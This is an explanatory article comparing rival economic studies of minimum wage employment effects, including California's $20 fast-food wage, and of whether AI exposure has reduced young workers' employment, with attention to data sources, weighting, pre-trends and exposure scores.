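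Even if none of the population decline had anything to do with the law, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez can still show a loss. They also measure jobs per person in logs, so the fall in that ratio is exactly the 1.38% fall in jobs minus the 0.81% fall in population, which they report as 0.56% because of rounding. That fall is statistically significant, but when large states count for more, it is 0.33% and not significant.

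The same ratio gives +0.11% in its ordinary form and −0.56% in logs, partly because each form relies on a different assumption about what would have happened without the law. If jobs per 100 people rise from 50 to 55 in the comparison state, using the ordinary form means assuming that a state that began at 60 would have added the same number and reached 65. Using logs means assuming it would have grown at the same rate and reached 66. Trends that are parallel in one form are generally not parallel in the other. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that a changing population pushes the ordinary form's result upwards, and they point out that Dube and Lindner later switched to logs.

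### Which jobs to count

The 2019 team counted jobs from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez counted jobs at every wage. This difference matters more than their emphasis on population suggests. If they fix the population but keep the original wage range and weights, the loss is about 0.24% of employment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

When every state counts equally, nearly two thirds of the 1.32% loss is among jobs paying more than $5 above the new minimum. Dube and Lindner would take that as a warning that the method is probably measuring the effect of some other difference between the states, because they think a minimum wage is very unlikely to have a major effect on jobs paying that much more. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reply that minimum wages put some firms out of business, and that a restaurant that closes lays off its manager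 as well as its dishwashers.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the numbers fit Dube and Lindner's better. In the equally weighted results, almost two better-paid jobs disappear for every net low-paid job lost. If failing low-wage firms were responsible, we would expect more low-paid jobs than better-paid ones to disappear, since most of those firms' staff are low-paid. This criticism applies less to the population-weighted results, where the loss of better-paid jobs is small and not statistically significant.

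### How much California should count

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez also reran Dube and Lindner's restaurant study using the same 60 events. Adjusting for population made little difference this time, but how the states were weighted mattered a great deal. Restaurant employment relative to population falls by 0.09% when large states count for more and by 1.0% when all states count equally, and the own-wage elasticity goes from −0.03 to −0.38. Without California and New York, both weightings show a fall of a little over 1%.

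Dube and Lindner had tried giving each event equal weight, which left the elasticity at 0.02, but Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez say that none of the published checks dropped the population weights. They attribute the effect of the two big states to their large cities, where they expect minimum wages to affect fewer workers. That explanation doesn't fit well with their own figures. The weighted rise in restaurant pay is 3.1% with California and New York included and 2.4% without them. If the law mattered less in those states, including them should make the rise smaller. Perhaps employers there have more power over wages, or the two states were booming for other reasons. The different results under the two weightings suggest that minimum wages don't have the same effect everywhere, but neither average explains why.

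The two sides differ little here. Dube and Zipperer call an elasticity of −0.38 small, and at that level a 10% rise in average pay still raises low-wage workers' total pay by about 6%. In his 2026 paper on California's fast-food wage, Dube also reports a median elasticity of −0.02 across 26 state events since 2010. A median counts each event once, so California's size can't explain why it is close to zero.

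### Which increases to count, and what came before them

A pre-trend is a gap between the compared groups that was already growing before the change being studied. Suppose a state raises its minimum wage when its employment has already been falling by 0.5% a year relative to other states, for reasons unrelated to pay. If that trend continues, relative employment will be 2.5% lower five years after the baseline, which is the year before the increase, and the drop will appear in an event study as an effect of the law. The researcher should be able to spot the problem on a chart, because relative employment will have been 1% higher two years before the baseline.

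Some of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's charts show employment falling in the year before the increase. They attribute this to overlap, because states often raise their minimum wages several times in a few years, so the period before one increase is also the period after another. They therefore kept only the first increase in each state and any later one at least five years after the last one kept, which cut the number of increases from 138 to 80. The early dip disappeared, and the estimated employment losses grew to about 0.9% when large states count for more and 1.5% when every state counts equally.

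This correction is sensible, but with fewer events the estimates are less precise, so a real pre-trend is harder to see. The later increases they dropped also still happened, and if the usual statistical adjustment for overlapping increases doesn't work, as Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue, those increases may have caused some of the larger loss.

Differences in event lists probably explain much of the disagreement about restaurants too. Only 38 of Dube and Lindner's 60 events match any of these 80. Many of the 80 that they leave out fell in years when the federal minimum also rose, which raises pay in the comparison states and makes the comparison less clear. Dube and Lindner avoid such years, but this shortens their follow-up. Four of their events, from 2006, contribute a single year, and only 18 contribute the full six. If employers cut jobs slowly, by closing or by buying machines, Dube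 and Lindner's average will miss some of the losses.

### The replies

Opponents of minimum wages welcomed the paper. Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026) quotes Jack Salmon of the Mercatus Center, who called it "a serious blow" to the research that finds little or no job loss. City Journal's coverage was more cautious. It put the typical loss at around 1% of employment, said the paper would not settle the debate, and mentioned prominent criticisms on Dube's X account. It also reported that the economist Jonathan Roth thought the pre-trend problem might be bigger than it looks in the charts.

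Roth (2024) warns that some newer methods calculate a chart's points before a policy change differently from the points after it, which can make a steady decline look like a sudden break at the moment of the change. For example, employment might fall by 0.5% every year. If each early point shows only the change since the previous year, while each later point shows the total change since the policy began, the chart will be level at first and then slope downwards. This warning doesn't obviously apply to Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's stacked charts, which measure every year from the same baseline. If those charts missed a pre-trend, there would need to be another explanation, such as imprecise estimates.

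Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote Dube and Lindner unfairly in one place. They present the statement that modern event studies "correctly show a null effect" as a finding about actual minimum wages, but it describes a computer simulation in which Dube and Lindner had set the true effect to zero. Dube and Lindner do believe that the real effects are small, but they didn't offer the simulation as evidence for that.

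### What more data could settle

Researchers could check several of the disputed points. If minimum wages drive people out of a state, the leavers should mostly be low-paid workers and their families, which could be checked with records that follow people across state lines. If closures explain the losses among better-paid staff, those losses should be concentrated in firms that employed many people at the minimum. Data from more years before each increase would make it easier to tell a pre-trend from chance. Either team could also run the other's list of events through its own equation, changing one rule at a time, to find out which rule produces the estimated loss of restaurant jobs.

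Other choices depend on what someone wants to know. An official considering a national minimum wage should include California and give it more weight than Wyoming, because more workers live there. A legislator in a small state would learn more from states like their own. Someone who wants to know whether residents can find work should look at jobs per person, while someone worried about the size of the state's economy should count jobs. The choice of wage range depends partly on whether someone cares about better-paid workers, but also on the factual question of whether the minimum wage affects them.

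The two teams could also see decades of public data when they made these choices. Each team can give a respectable reason for every choice, but its choices favour the answer it had already defended for years. Readers can't tell from the published estimates whether either team picked its methods to get that answer.

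## Has more evidence narrowed the minimum wage dispute?

Economists have published at least 89 studies of American minimum wages and employment since 1992, and they disagree about what the studies show. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected economists' summaries of this research. Some wrote that minimum wages don't reduce employment, others that the evidence was mixed, and a few that most of it pointed to job losses. In Neumark and Shirley's own count, 79% of the estimates were negative, which supports the last group. Dube and Zipperer later reviewed much of the same research and put the median own-wage elasticity at −0.13, a small loss of jobs. In studies covering most low-wage workers, the median was 0.02, close to zero.

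### How both reviews can be right

Neumark and Shirley reviewed 70 American papers. Many of the papers include estimates that their authors distrust, so for 57 of them, Neumark and Shirley emailed the authors to ask which estimate best captured their conclusion. They got answers for 48. One of the two had written or co-written 11 of the remaining 13 papers. Of the resulting estimates, 46% were negative and statistically significant, and fewer than 4% were positive and significant. If minimum wages had no effect, about half the estimates should have been positive.

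Dube and Zipperer set out to measure job losses relative to gains in pay. They chose one estimate from each study, included 16 published studies from Europe and Canada, and required evidence that pay had risen. Their public list, the *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer 2025), has since grown from 88 studies to 97.

Dube and Zipperer also checked why the two reviews differ, using only published American studies:

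| Which review includes the study | Number of studies | Share with a positive effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36 | 36% |
| Only Dube and Zipperer | 20 | 50% |
| Only Neumark and Shirley | 33 | 15% |

The two teams mostly read the same papers the same way, agreeing on the direction of the effect in 33 of the 36 studies they shared. Most of the 20 studies that Neumark and Shirley lacked came out in 2021 or later, around the time they finished. Of the 33 studies that only Neumark and Shirley included, Dube and Zipperer excluded 31 because the studies had no usable wage estimate. Across all 89 studies, a little under a third of the effects are positive.

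The wage requirement makes sense for estimating the size of an effect, but it is a weaker reason to ignore whether a study found that jobs rose or fell. Some of the excluded studies didn't look at pay, and the minimum wage may well have raised it. Still, the excluded studies report much more negative effects on jobs than the rest, as we'd expect if some of them wrongly attributed job losses to the minimum wage.

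Neumark and Shirley's figures can't show whether the job losses are large, because most of them measure changes in employment against changes in the legal minimum rather than in workers' pay. Their median elasticity is −0.115. If a 10% increase in the minimum raised average pay in the group studied by 5%, the own-wage elasticity would be −0.23, which Dube and Zipperer would call small. If it raised average pay by 1.5%, the own-wage elasticity would be about −0.77, close to their cutoff for a large effect.

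Most studies find some job loss, but in the typical study with a wage estimate, the loss is small compared with the pay gain. At an elasticity of −0.13, low-wage workers as a group keep about 87% of the extra pay they would have had without job losses. But 12 of the 72 published studies in Dube and Zipperer's review find large losses, with an elasticity below −0.8.

### Which workers to follow

The evidence of job losses is weakest in studies of whole industries. Neumark and Shirley found a median elasticity of only −0.023 in studies of restaurants, shops and other low-wage industries. Studies that followed workers whose pay the law directly affected had a mean elasticity of −0.27, and almost all of these studies found losses. Neumark and Shirley attribute the difference to employers replacing less skilled workers with more skilled ones. If a restaurant replaces a 17-year-old with a 25-year-old,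 only a study that followed the 17-year-old will record a loss.

Studies that follow individuals have a weakness too. As Neumark and Shirley acknowledge, they tend to miss people who had no job before the increase and got one, or failed to get one, afterwards. Dube and Zipperer's 21 studies of broad groups include some that followed existing workers and some newer ones that count every low-paid job in a state. Such a count shows whether the number of low-paid jobs fell, but not who gets them, which may matter more to the 17-year-old's parents.

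The reviews also disagree about whether newer research finds smaller losses. In Dube and Zipperer's collection, the median elasticity was −0.45 for studies published in the 2000s and 0.00 for those published since 2020. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, Zipperer attributes the change to better methods. Neumark and Shirley found no trend, perhaps partly because they fitted a straight line to estimates that didn't move in one. Three of their four largest positive estimates came from very early studies, so a dip in the 2000s followed by a recovery could leave the line flat. Newer methods don't guarantee a result near zero, as Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez showed with event studies of restaurants.

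### Studies that never appeared

Publication bias occurs when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others. Suppose the true effect of minimum wages on employment is zero and many teams run small studies, each with a standard error of 0.1. About one study in 40 will find an elasticity of −0.2 or worse by chance. If journals accept only those results, every published study will show substantial job losses. A study with a standard error of 0.02 needs an estimate of only −0.04 to be statistically significant, so the least precise published studies will report the largest losses.

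Researchers look for this pattern in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They can fit a line relating the estimates to their standard errors, then extend it to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley did this in 2009 and concluded that little or no job loss remained after they corrected for the pattern.

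Later work found less publication bias. According to Neumark and Shirley, Paul Wolfson and Dale Belman's 2019 meta-analysis of newer American studies found little sign of it and estimated an employment elasticity of about −0.1 with respect to the minimum wage for teenagers and other low-skilled groups. Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy found that significant results were more likely to be published, but found no statistically significant evidence that journals preferred results showing job losses to those showing gains. Favoring significant results in either direction would still exaggerate the typical job loss, because most significant results are negative.

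Neither review corrects for publication bias, and the two teams give similar reasons. A better comparison group often leaves a researcher with less data, so the best studies may have the largest standard errors. If those studies also find the largest losses, the correction will treat a real effect as bias. Dube and Zipperer make the same point about precision, although they think the better studies find smaller losses. Adding unpublished papers changes their median only from −0.13 to −0.14. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither list would include studies that researchers abandoned.

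### California's $20 fast-food wage

California gave both sides a chance to study a much higher minimum wage with official data. In September 2023 the state passed AB 1228, which raised the minimum for fast-food workers from $16 to $20 an hour on April 1, 2024. The law covers chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. Independent restaurants and full-service restaurants kept the general $16 minimum.

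The first paper in the exchange, *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025), used the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a count of jobs based on employers' reports for unemployment insurance. Between September 2023 and September 2024, fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country. After adjustment for earlier trends, the fall was 3.2%, or about 18,000 jobs. Pay rose by about 8%, and the own-wage elasticities (the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in pay) ranged from −0.29 to −0.49, according to a passage quoted by the California Globe.

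Dube discussed those results in 2026 and reached a different conclusion using data from the same source up to September 2025. Pay had risen by about 7%. An ordinary difference-in-differences calculation gave an elasticity of −0.19, but his preferred method gave −0.04. He also used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), official data that link workers to employers and so show how many people leave. In the 16 versions of the analysis that used the QWI, the change in employment ranged from a 0.6% fall to a 1.7% rise.

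Clemens's team then revised their paper, adding the QWI and responding to Dube. The new version, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), reports a median estimated fall in employment after one year of 3% in the QCEW and 1.5% in the QWI. After two years, both sources show a fall of about 3.5%.

Timing therefore explains part of the disagreement. Dube's QWI data ended in December 2024, only nine months after the new minimum took effect, and the losses that Clemens and colleagues find in the QWI more than doubled between the first year and the second. But timing doesn't explain the QCEW results, because Dube's QCEW data cover 18 months under the new minimum.

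Dube thinks that lower staff turnover explains some of the losses in the QCEW. The QCEW counts everyone a restaurant paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If a cook quits during that period and a replacement starts, the restaurant reports both, so 20 positions can appear as 21 workers. When fewer people quit, the count falls even if the restaurant has as many positions as before. According to a summary of his paper, Dube found that the share of workers leaving each quarter, initially 25% to 30%, fell by 3 to 6 percentage points.

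The fall in departures can't explain a loss of 3%. Two weeks is about two thirteenths of a quarter, so with fortnightly pay, fewer departures would reduce the count by 0.5% to 0.9% at most, even if restaurants replaced every leaver immediately. Lower turnover matters more as evidence about how the labour market works. If better pay persuades people to stay, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, as the monopsony model predicts. But workers may also stay because fewer restaurants are hiring.

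### Building a comparison for California

Dube's preferred method is synthetic difference-in-differences. Instead of giving every comparison state equal weight, it gives more weight to those that together followed California's path before the law. Here is a simplified example, with invented employment figures that all start at 100:

| | Two years before | One year before | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
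| California | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| State A | 100 | 104 | 106 |
| State B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A and B weighted equally | 100 | 102 | 103 |
| 25% A and 75% B | 100 | 101 | 101.5 |

California's employment didn't change after the law. The equally weighted states gained 1, so an ordinary comparison with the year before gives an effect of −1. But those states were already growing faster than California. The mixture in the last row matches California before the law and then gains 0.5, so the estimated effect is −0.5. The full method needs only the paths to match, not the levels. It also gives more weight to the earlier quarters that best predict the comparison states' later employment, so an unusual quarter during the pandemic can count for less.

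With the real data, the method reduced Dube's estimated loss from 1.4% to 0.3%. He started with 20 states that still use the federal minimum of $7.25, and the method gave Idaho 61% of the weight and Utah 22%, with most of the rest split among Pennsylvania, Texas and Georgia. If something unrelated to wages had cut Idaho's fast-food jobs by 1%, California's estimated loss would look about 0.6 points smaller, more than half the difference between Dube's two estimates. Card and Krueger faced a similar problem with Pennsylvania in 1992.

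A good match before the law is some evidence that the mixture is a fair comparison, but other mixtures may match about as well and give different answers. Dube also found that pay rose by 10% to 12% at firms with at least 500 employees and by only 1% to 2% at the smallest ones, which the law doesn't cover. That gap is good evidence that the law raised pay, but it doesn't show that Idaho is a good guide to jobs in California.

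Researchers can test how much the choice of comparison matters by trying many comparisons. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) responded to Dube again in October with *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls*. A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of places built to resemble the one under study. A thousand of them can show whether a result came from one unusual mixture, but all of them depend on the assumption that California would have kept following similar places without the minimum wage increase.

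Another way to get a better comparison is to use data on individual establishments, as *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, September 2026) does. Industry totals combine covered chains with exempt restaurants, so they can hide jobs that moved from one to the other.

### The rival findings on one scale

Clemens and colleagues emphasise the percentage of jobs lost and Dube emphasises elasticities, so their results are hard to compare. The table below puts them in the same terms using simple arithmetic on published figures, a conversion neither team made. If 18,000 jobs are 3.2% of the total, California had about 560,000 fast-food jobs. Multiplying Dube's elasticities by a 7% pay rise gives the percentage change in jobs. The last column combines the change in jobs with the pay rise, using 8% for Clemens and colleagues and 7% for Dube.

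| Estimate | Change in employment | Change in jobs | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, July 2025 | −3.2% | −18,000 | +4.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues, QWI after one year | −1.5% | −8,400 | +6.4% |
| Clemens and colleagues, either source after two years | −3.5% | −20,000 | +4.2% |
| Dube, ordinary difference-in-differences | −1.3% | −7,500 | +5.6% |
| Dube, synthetic difference-in-differences | −0.3% | −1,600 | +6.7% |
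| Dube, most negative of 32 versions | −2.0% | −11,000 | +4.8% |
| Dube, most positive of 32 versions | +1.8% | +10,000 | +8.9% |

The two sides' results overlap. The most negative version of Dube's analysis implies more lost jobs than Clemens and colleagues' one-year estimate from the QWI. Clemens and colleagues' two-year estimate is outside Dube's range, so the most useful new evidence would come from applying Dube's method to a full two years of data from both sources.

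The two sides' main figures are also much closer than they were in New Jersey, where the telephone survey and the payroll records were almost 18 percentage points apart. In California, the estimated losses of 3.5% and 0.3% are about three points apart. Much of the improvement probably comes from using official records that both teams can check, rather than data that each side collected for itself. But three points still means about 18,000 jobs.

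Every estimate in the table implies that fast-food workers as a group earned more after the law. The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* likewise argues that a slight fall in employment wouldn't mean the law had harmed workers on net.

### What happened to prices

Both sides accept that restaurants passed some of the cost on to customers. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, which found that the law raised weekly pay by 11%, caused no job losses and raised prices by about 1.5%, or six cents on a $4 item. Reich used job postings, payroll data from the payments company Square, phone location data and DoorDash menus. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used official price indices and found that prices for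 restaurant food of all kinds rose by 3.3% to 3.6% in four Californian metropolitan areas relative to 17 others.

The larger increase is in the broader category, which is odd because the law didn't apply to many of the restaurants in it. Clemens and colleagues think that full-service restaurants also raised their prices, and that fast-food restaurants changed how they operated and the quality of what they sold. Grocery prices didn't rise similarly, so a general increase in California's food prices is an unlikely explanation.

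The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* that the price and employment results support each other. If sales fall by 0.8% for each 1% rise in prices, the estimated price increases, which work out to about 5%, imply that fast-food sales fell by about 4%, close to the 3.2% fall in jobs. But the same calculation also supports the other side's estimates. Reich's 1.5% price rise implies a 1.2% fall in sales, close to Dube's ordinary estimate for jobs, so this check can't show which pair of estimates is right.

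Judging by labour costs, the true price rise may be between the two. If wages make up 30% of a restaurant's costs, an 8% pay rise increases its total costs by about 2.4%. A 5% price rise would need another explanation, such as suppliers also raising their prices. A rise of 1.5% would mean that restaurants absorbed part of the cost or saved money elsewhere, perhaps by training fewer new staff.

### How high a minimum wage can go

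The two sides now agree that minimum wages raise pay, and neither usually finds that a moderate increase eliminates a large share of jobs. Even Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez estimate that restaurants lose 2% or less of their jobs when the minimum wage rises by 10%. Neumark's side still thinks such losses can cancel out much or all of the gain in total pay, while Dube's side thinks this seldom happens.

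Tabarrok and Dube disagree more about high minimums. *Minimum wage effects and monopsony explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2023) studied California and New York as they moved towards $15. By 2019 California's minimum was $12, and New York's fast-food minimum was $15 in New York City and $12.75 elsewhere in the state. Fast-food workers' earnings had risen substantially, with no significant fall in employment. Tabarrok doubts that results like these apply to larger increases and thinks job losses are starting to show under California's $20 wage. Dube sees the same policy as evidence that even a much higher minimum can have close to no effect on employment.

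Economists often measure how high a minimum wage is by dividing it by the median hourly wage. According to Dube, the ratio was between 0.42 and 0.62 in earlier state increases and about 0.77 for California's fast-food wage. Even the monopsony model predicts job losses once the minimum is high enough. The practical problem is finding where those losses begin, and California is the only state that has tried a ratio this high.

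A minimum wage that covers only chains is also an imperfect guide to one that covers everyone. Customers could switch from a chain to an exempt restaurant, which would make the chains' job losses larger than under a general minimum. Workers who lost a job at a chain could also look for one at an exempt restaurant, whereas under a general minimum those restaurants would have to pay the higher wage too. If job losses are still growing after two years, as Clemens and colleagues' QWI estimates suggest they might be, neither team has yet measured the full effect.

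A national minimum would also be higher relative to local pay in some places than in others. Dube's ratio implies a median wage of about $26 an hour in California, so a $15 federal minimum would be 58% of the median there, within the range that researchers have often studied. In a state with a median wage of $20, it would be 75% of the median, almost as high a share as California's fast-food wage is of that state's median.

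## Why do studies of AI and young workers' jobs disagree?

In August 2026, three Stanford economists reported that Americans in their early twenties were losing ground in occupations whose work AI can do. A month later, two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. Competent critics take both studies seriously, and both teams say their findings describe what happened and don't show what AI caused. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things, among different people, over different periods. The remaining disagreement is in some ways harder to resolve than the one over minimum wages.

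### The main studies

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. Their sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is observed doing.

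Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. Instead they had 89, which is 19% fewer. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since those in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

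Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

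Three other projects looked for effects elsewhere. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked American firms' spending on AI, recorded by the payments company Ramp, to staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce, a method its researchers describe in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports on the Lab's latest analysis, of October 14, 2026.

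| Study | Data end | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% below the less exposed group's path |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Recent graduates with earlier years and other groups | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Danish chatbot users and non-users in 11 occupations | Average effects on earnings and hours no larger than 2% |
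| Kharazian and colleagues | February 2026 | Firms that bought AI earlier and later | 10.2% more staff at the heaviest buyers |
| Yale Budget Lab | Update of October 2026 | AI use and employment across the workforce | No clear link |

### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use a score by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who asked GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, and half if the chatbot would need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four meet the threshold with a chatbot alone and another four with extra software, it scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

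Other scores measure what people do with AI. The AI company Anthropic publishes the share of conversations with its model Claude that concern each occupation's tasks, and classifies those conversations by whether Claude does the task or helps a person do it. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two Anthropic economists, combines actual use with what AI could do in theory. Kharazian and colleagues point out that AI could in theory do 94% of computing and mathematical tasks, but only 33% showed meaningful use. They also cite a comparison of seven scores in which computer programmers ranked in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another.

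The choice of exposure score doesn't seem to explain the Stanford result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% with each of five alternative scores. The type of use matters more, since young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, with no similar decline where people mostly use it for help. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, because it's hard to see why a recession or a rise in interest rates would produce the same pattern.

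But scores go out of date. The AI company Cohere (2026) notes that a fixed score describes particular AI systems at a particular moment. If systems newer than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, have affected occupations rated as safe, the comparison group has lost jobs too, and the gap between the groups understates AI's effect. Scores also can't distinguish a firm that uses AI from one that doesn't if both employ identical accountants.

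### Jobs, unemployment and pay

An occupation can lose young workers without any of them becoming unemployed. Suppose 100 people graduate from university each year. One year, 60 find work in exposed occupations, 36 find other work and 4 are unemployed. A few years later, the numbers are 50, 46 and 4. Employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 17%, but unemployment is the same. Something like this happened in the ADP sample, where growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, so total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

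The official unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore calculated a broader rate that included graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This rate was nearly two points higher, but it still didn't increase significantly in 2026. It also doesn't measure whether graduates ended up in worse jobs.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the most AI-exposed new graduates had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The employment result could still be consistent with Fairlie and Wu's. If the most exposed graduates are a fifth of the total, a 5-point fall among them lowers the average by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. Some of them may also have gone back to university, in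 which case Fairlie and Wu would not count them.

The earnings result and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations can both be right, although they also seem to contradict each other. If a graduate takes a job in a shop because a bank isn't hiring, her earnings are lower even though neither employer has changed what it pays.

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, use a different measure, claims for unemployment benefits by occupation. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) reports that they found no statewide spike in claims from exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but did find more claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations and from exposed workers around San Francisco. People generally need a recent work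 history to claim, so a graduate whom nobody hired won't appear in these records. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as the ADP data suggest, benefit claims are a poor measure of the effect.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

A more direct test is to compare employers that have adopted AI with similar ones that haven't. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, in occupations such as accounting, software development and customer support. They too found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers any more than others had.

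This is the strongest evidence against the idea that employers are replacing beginners with AI, because firms using the technology should be the first to do so. But the data end in 2024, so they offer little evidence about more recent systems, and the non-adopters were also exposed to AI. Even where the employer neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work. A translation agency that doesn't use AI can also lose customers to chatbots. Both kinds of exposure would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they would if non-adopters had no contact with AI.

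Kharazian and colleagues studied 21,559 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. Over the first two years, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee ended up with 10.2% more staff, and 12% more entry-level staff, than firms that only later began spending as much. Adopters that spent less showed no significant change.

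Firms that bought AI were already larger and growing faster. Comparing them with later buyers accounts for some of this difference, but it doesn't help when a firm raises money and then hires people and buys software in the same month. The definition of a heavy buyer makes the problem slightly worse because it divides spending in the first three months by the number of staff *before* adoption. If a firm of 50 people hires ten more and buys a licence for everyone, it appears to spend up to 20% more per employee than a firm that hired nobody, so some firms will count as heavy buyers because they were growing.

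A growing firm may also take business from its competitors. If AI helps one company hire ten people and its rivals cut ten jobs, the study records a gain even though total employment hasn't changed. The results are good evidence that firms which buy a lot of AI have not generally been shrinking, but they don't show that AI adds jobs to the economy.

### Payroll clients and national surveys

ADP's clients include a larger share of large firms and AI-exposed occupations than the American economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the sample against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. The figures below show how much further young workers' employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

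| Sector | ADP | ACS (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The two sources give very similar results for offices but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed its population estimates in 2024 to improve its count of migrants and advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without adjusting for population widens the overall ACS gap to 4.7 points, still far short of 13.2. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for the whole country, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn.

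The CPS is nationally representative but much smaller, and when the Stanford team divided it by age and occupation, the results were too noisy to be much use. Studies that use the CPS also disagree. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same survey with a different exposure score and linked higher exposure to lower employment.

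### When the decline began

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements did fall more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall started in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If so, AI can't have caused the early part of it. Higher interest rates are an obvious possible cause, since American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release.

The Stanford team replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They showed that occupations more exposed to AI are on the whole *less* sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing but has little work that AI can do. In their August paper, adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 17.9 points to 17.8.

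That isn't conclusive, because the team's measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss what happened when borrowing became expensive for software companies in 2022. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had levelled off and started to fall, which is stronger evidence. But in the February reply, the team conceded that at least part of the earlier fall had other causes, because the decline became significant only in 2024 when they adjusted for what was happening at each firm.

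The pandemic also complicates the evidence. Exposed occupations did well in 2020, when office staff could work from home. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by mid-2026 relative employment had fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

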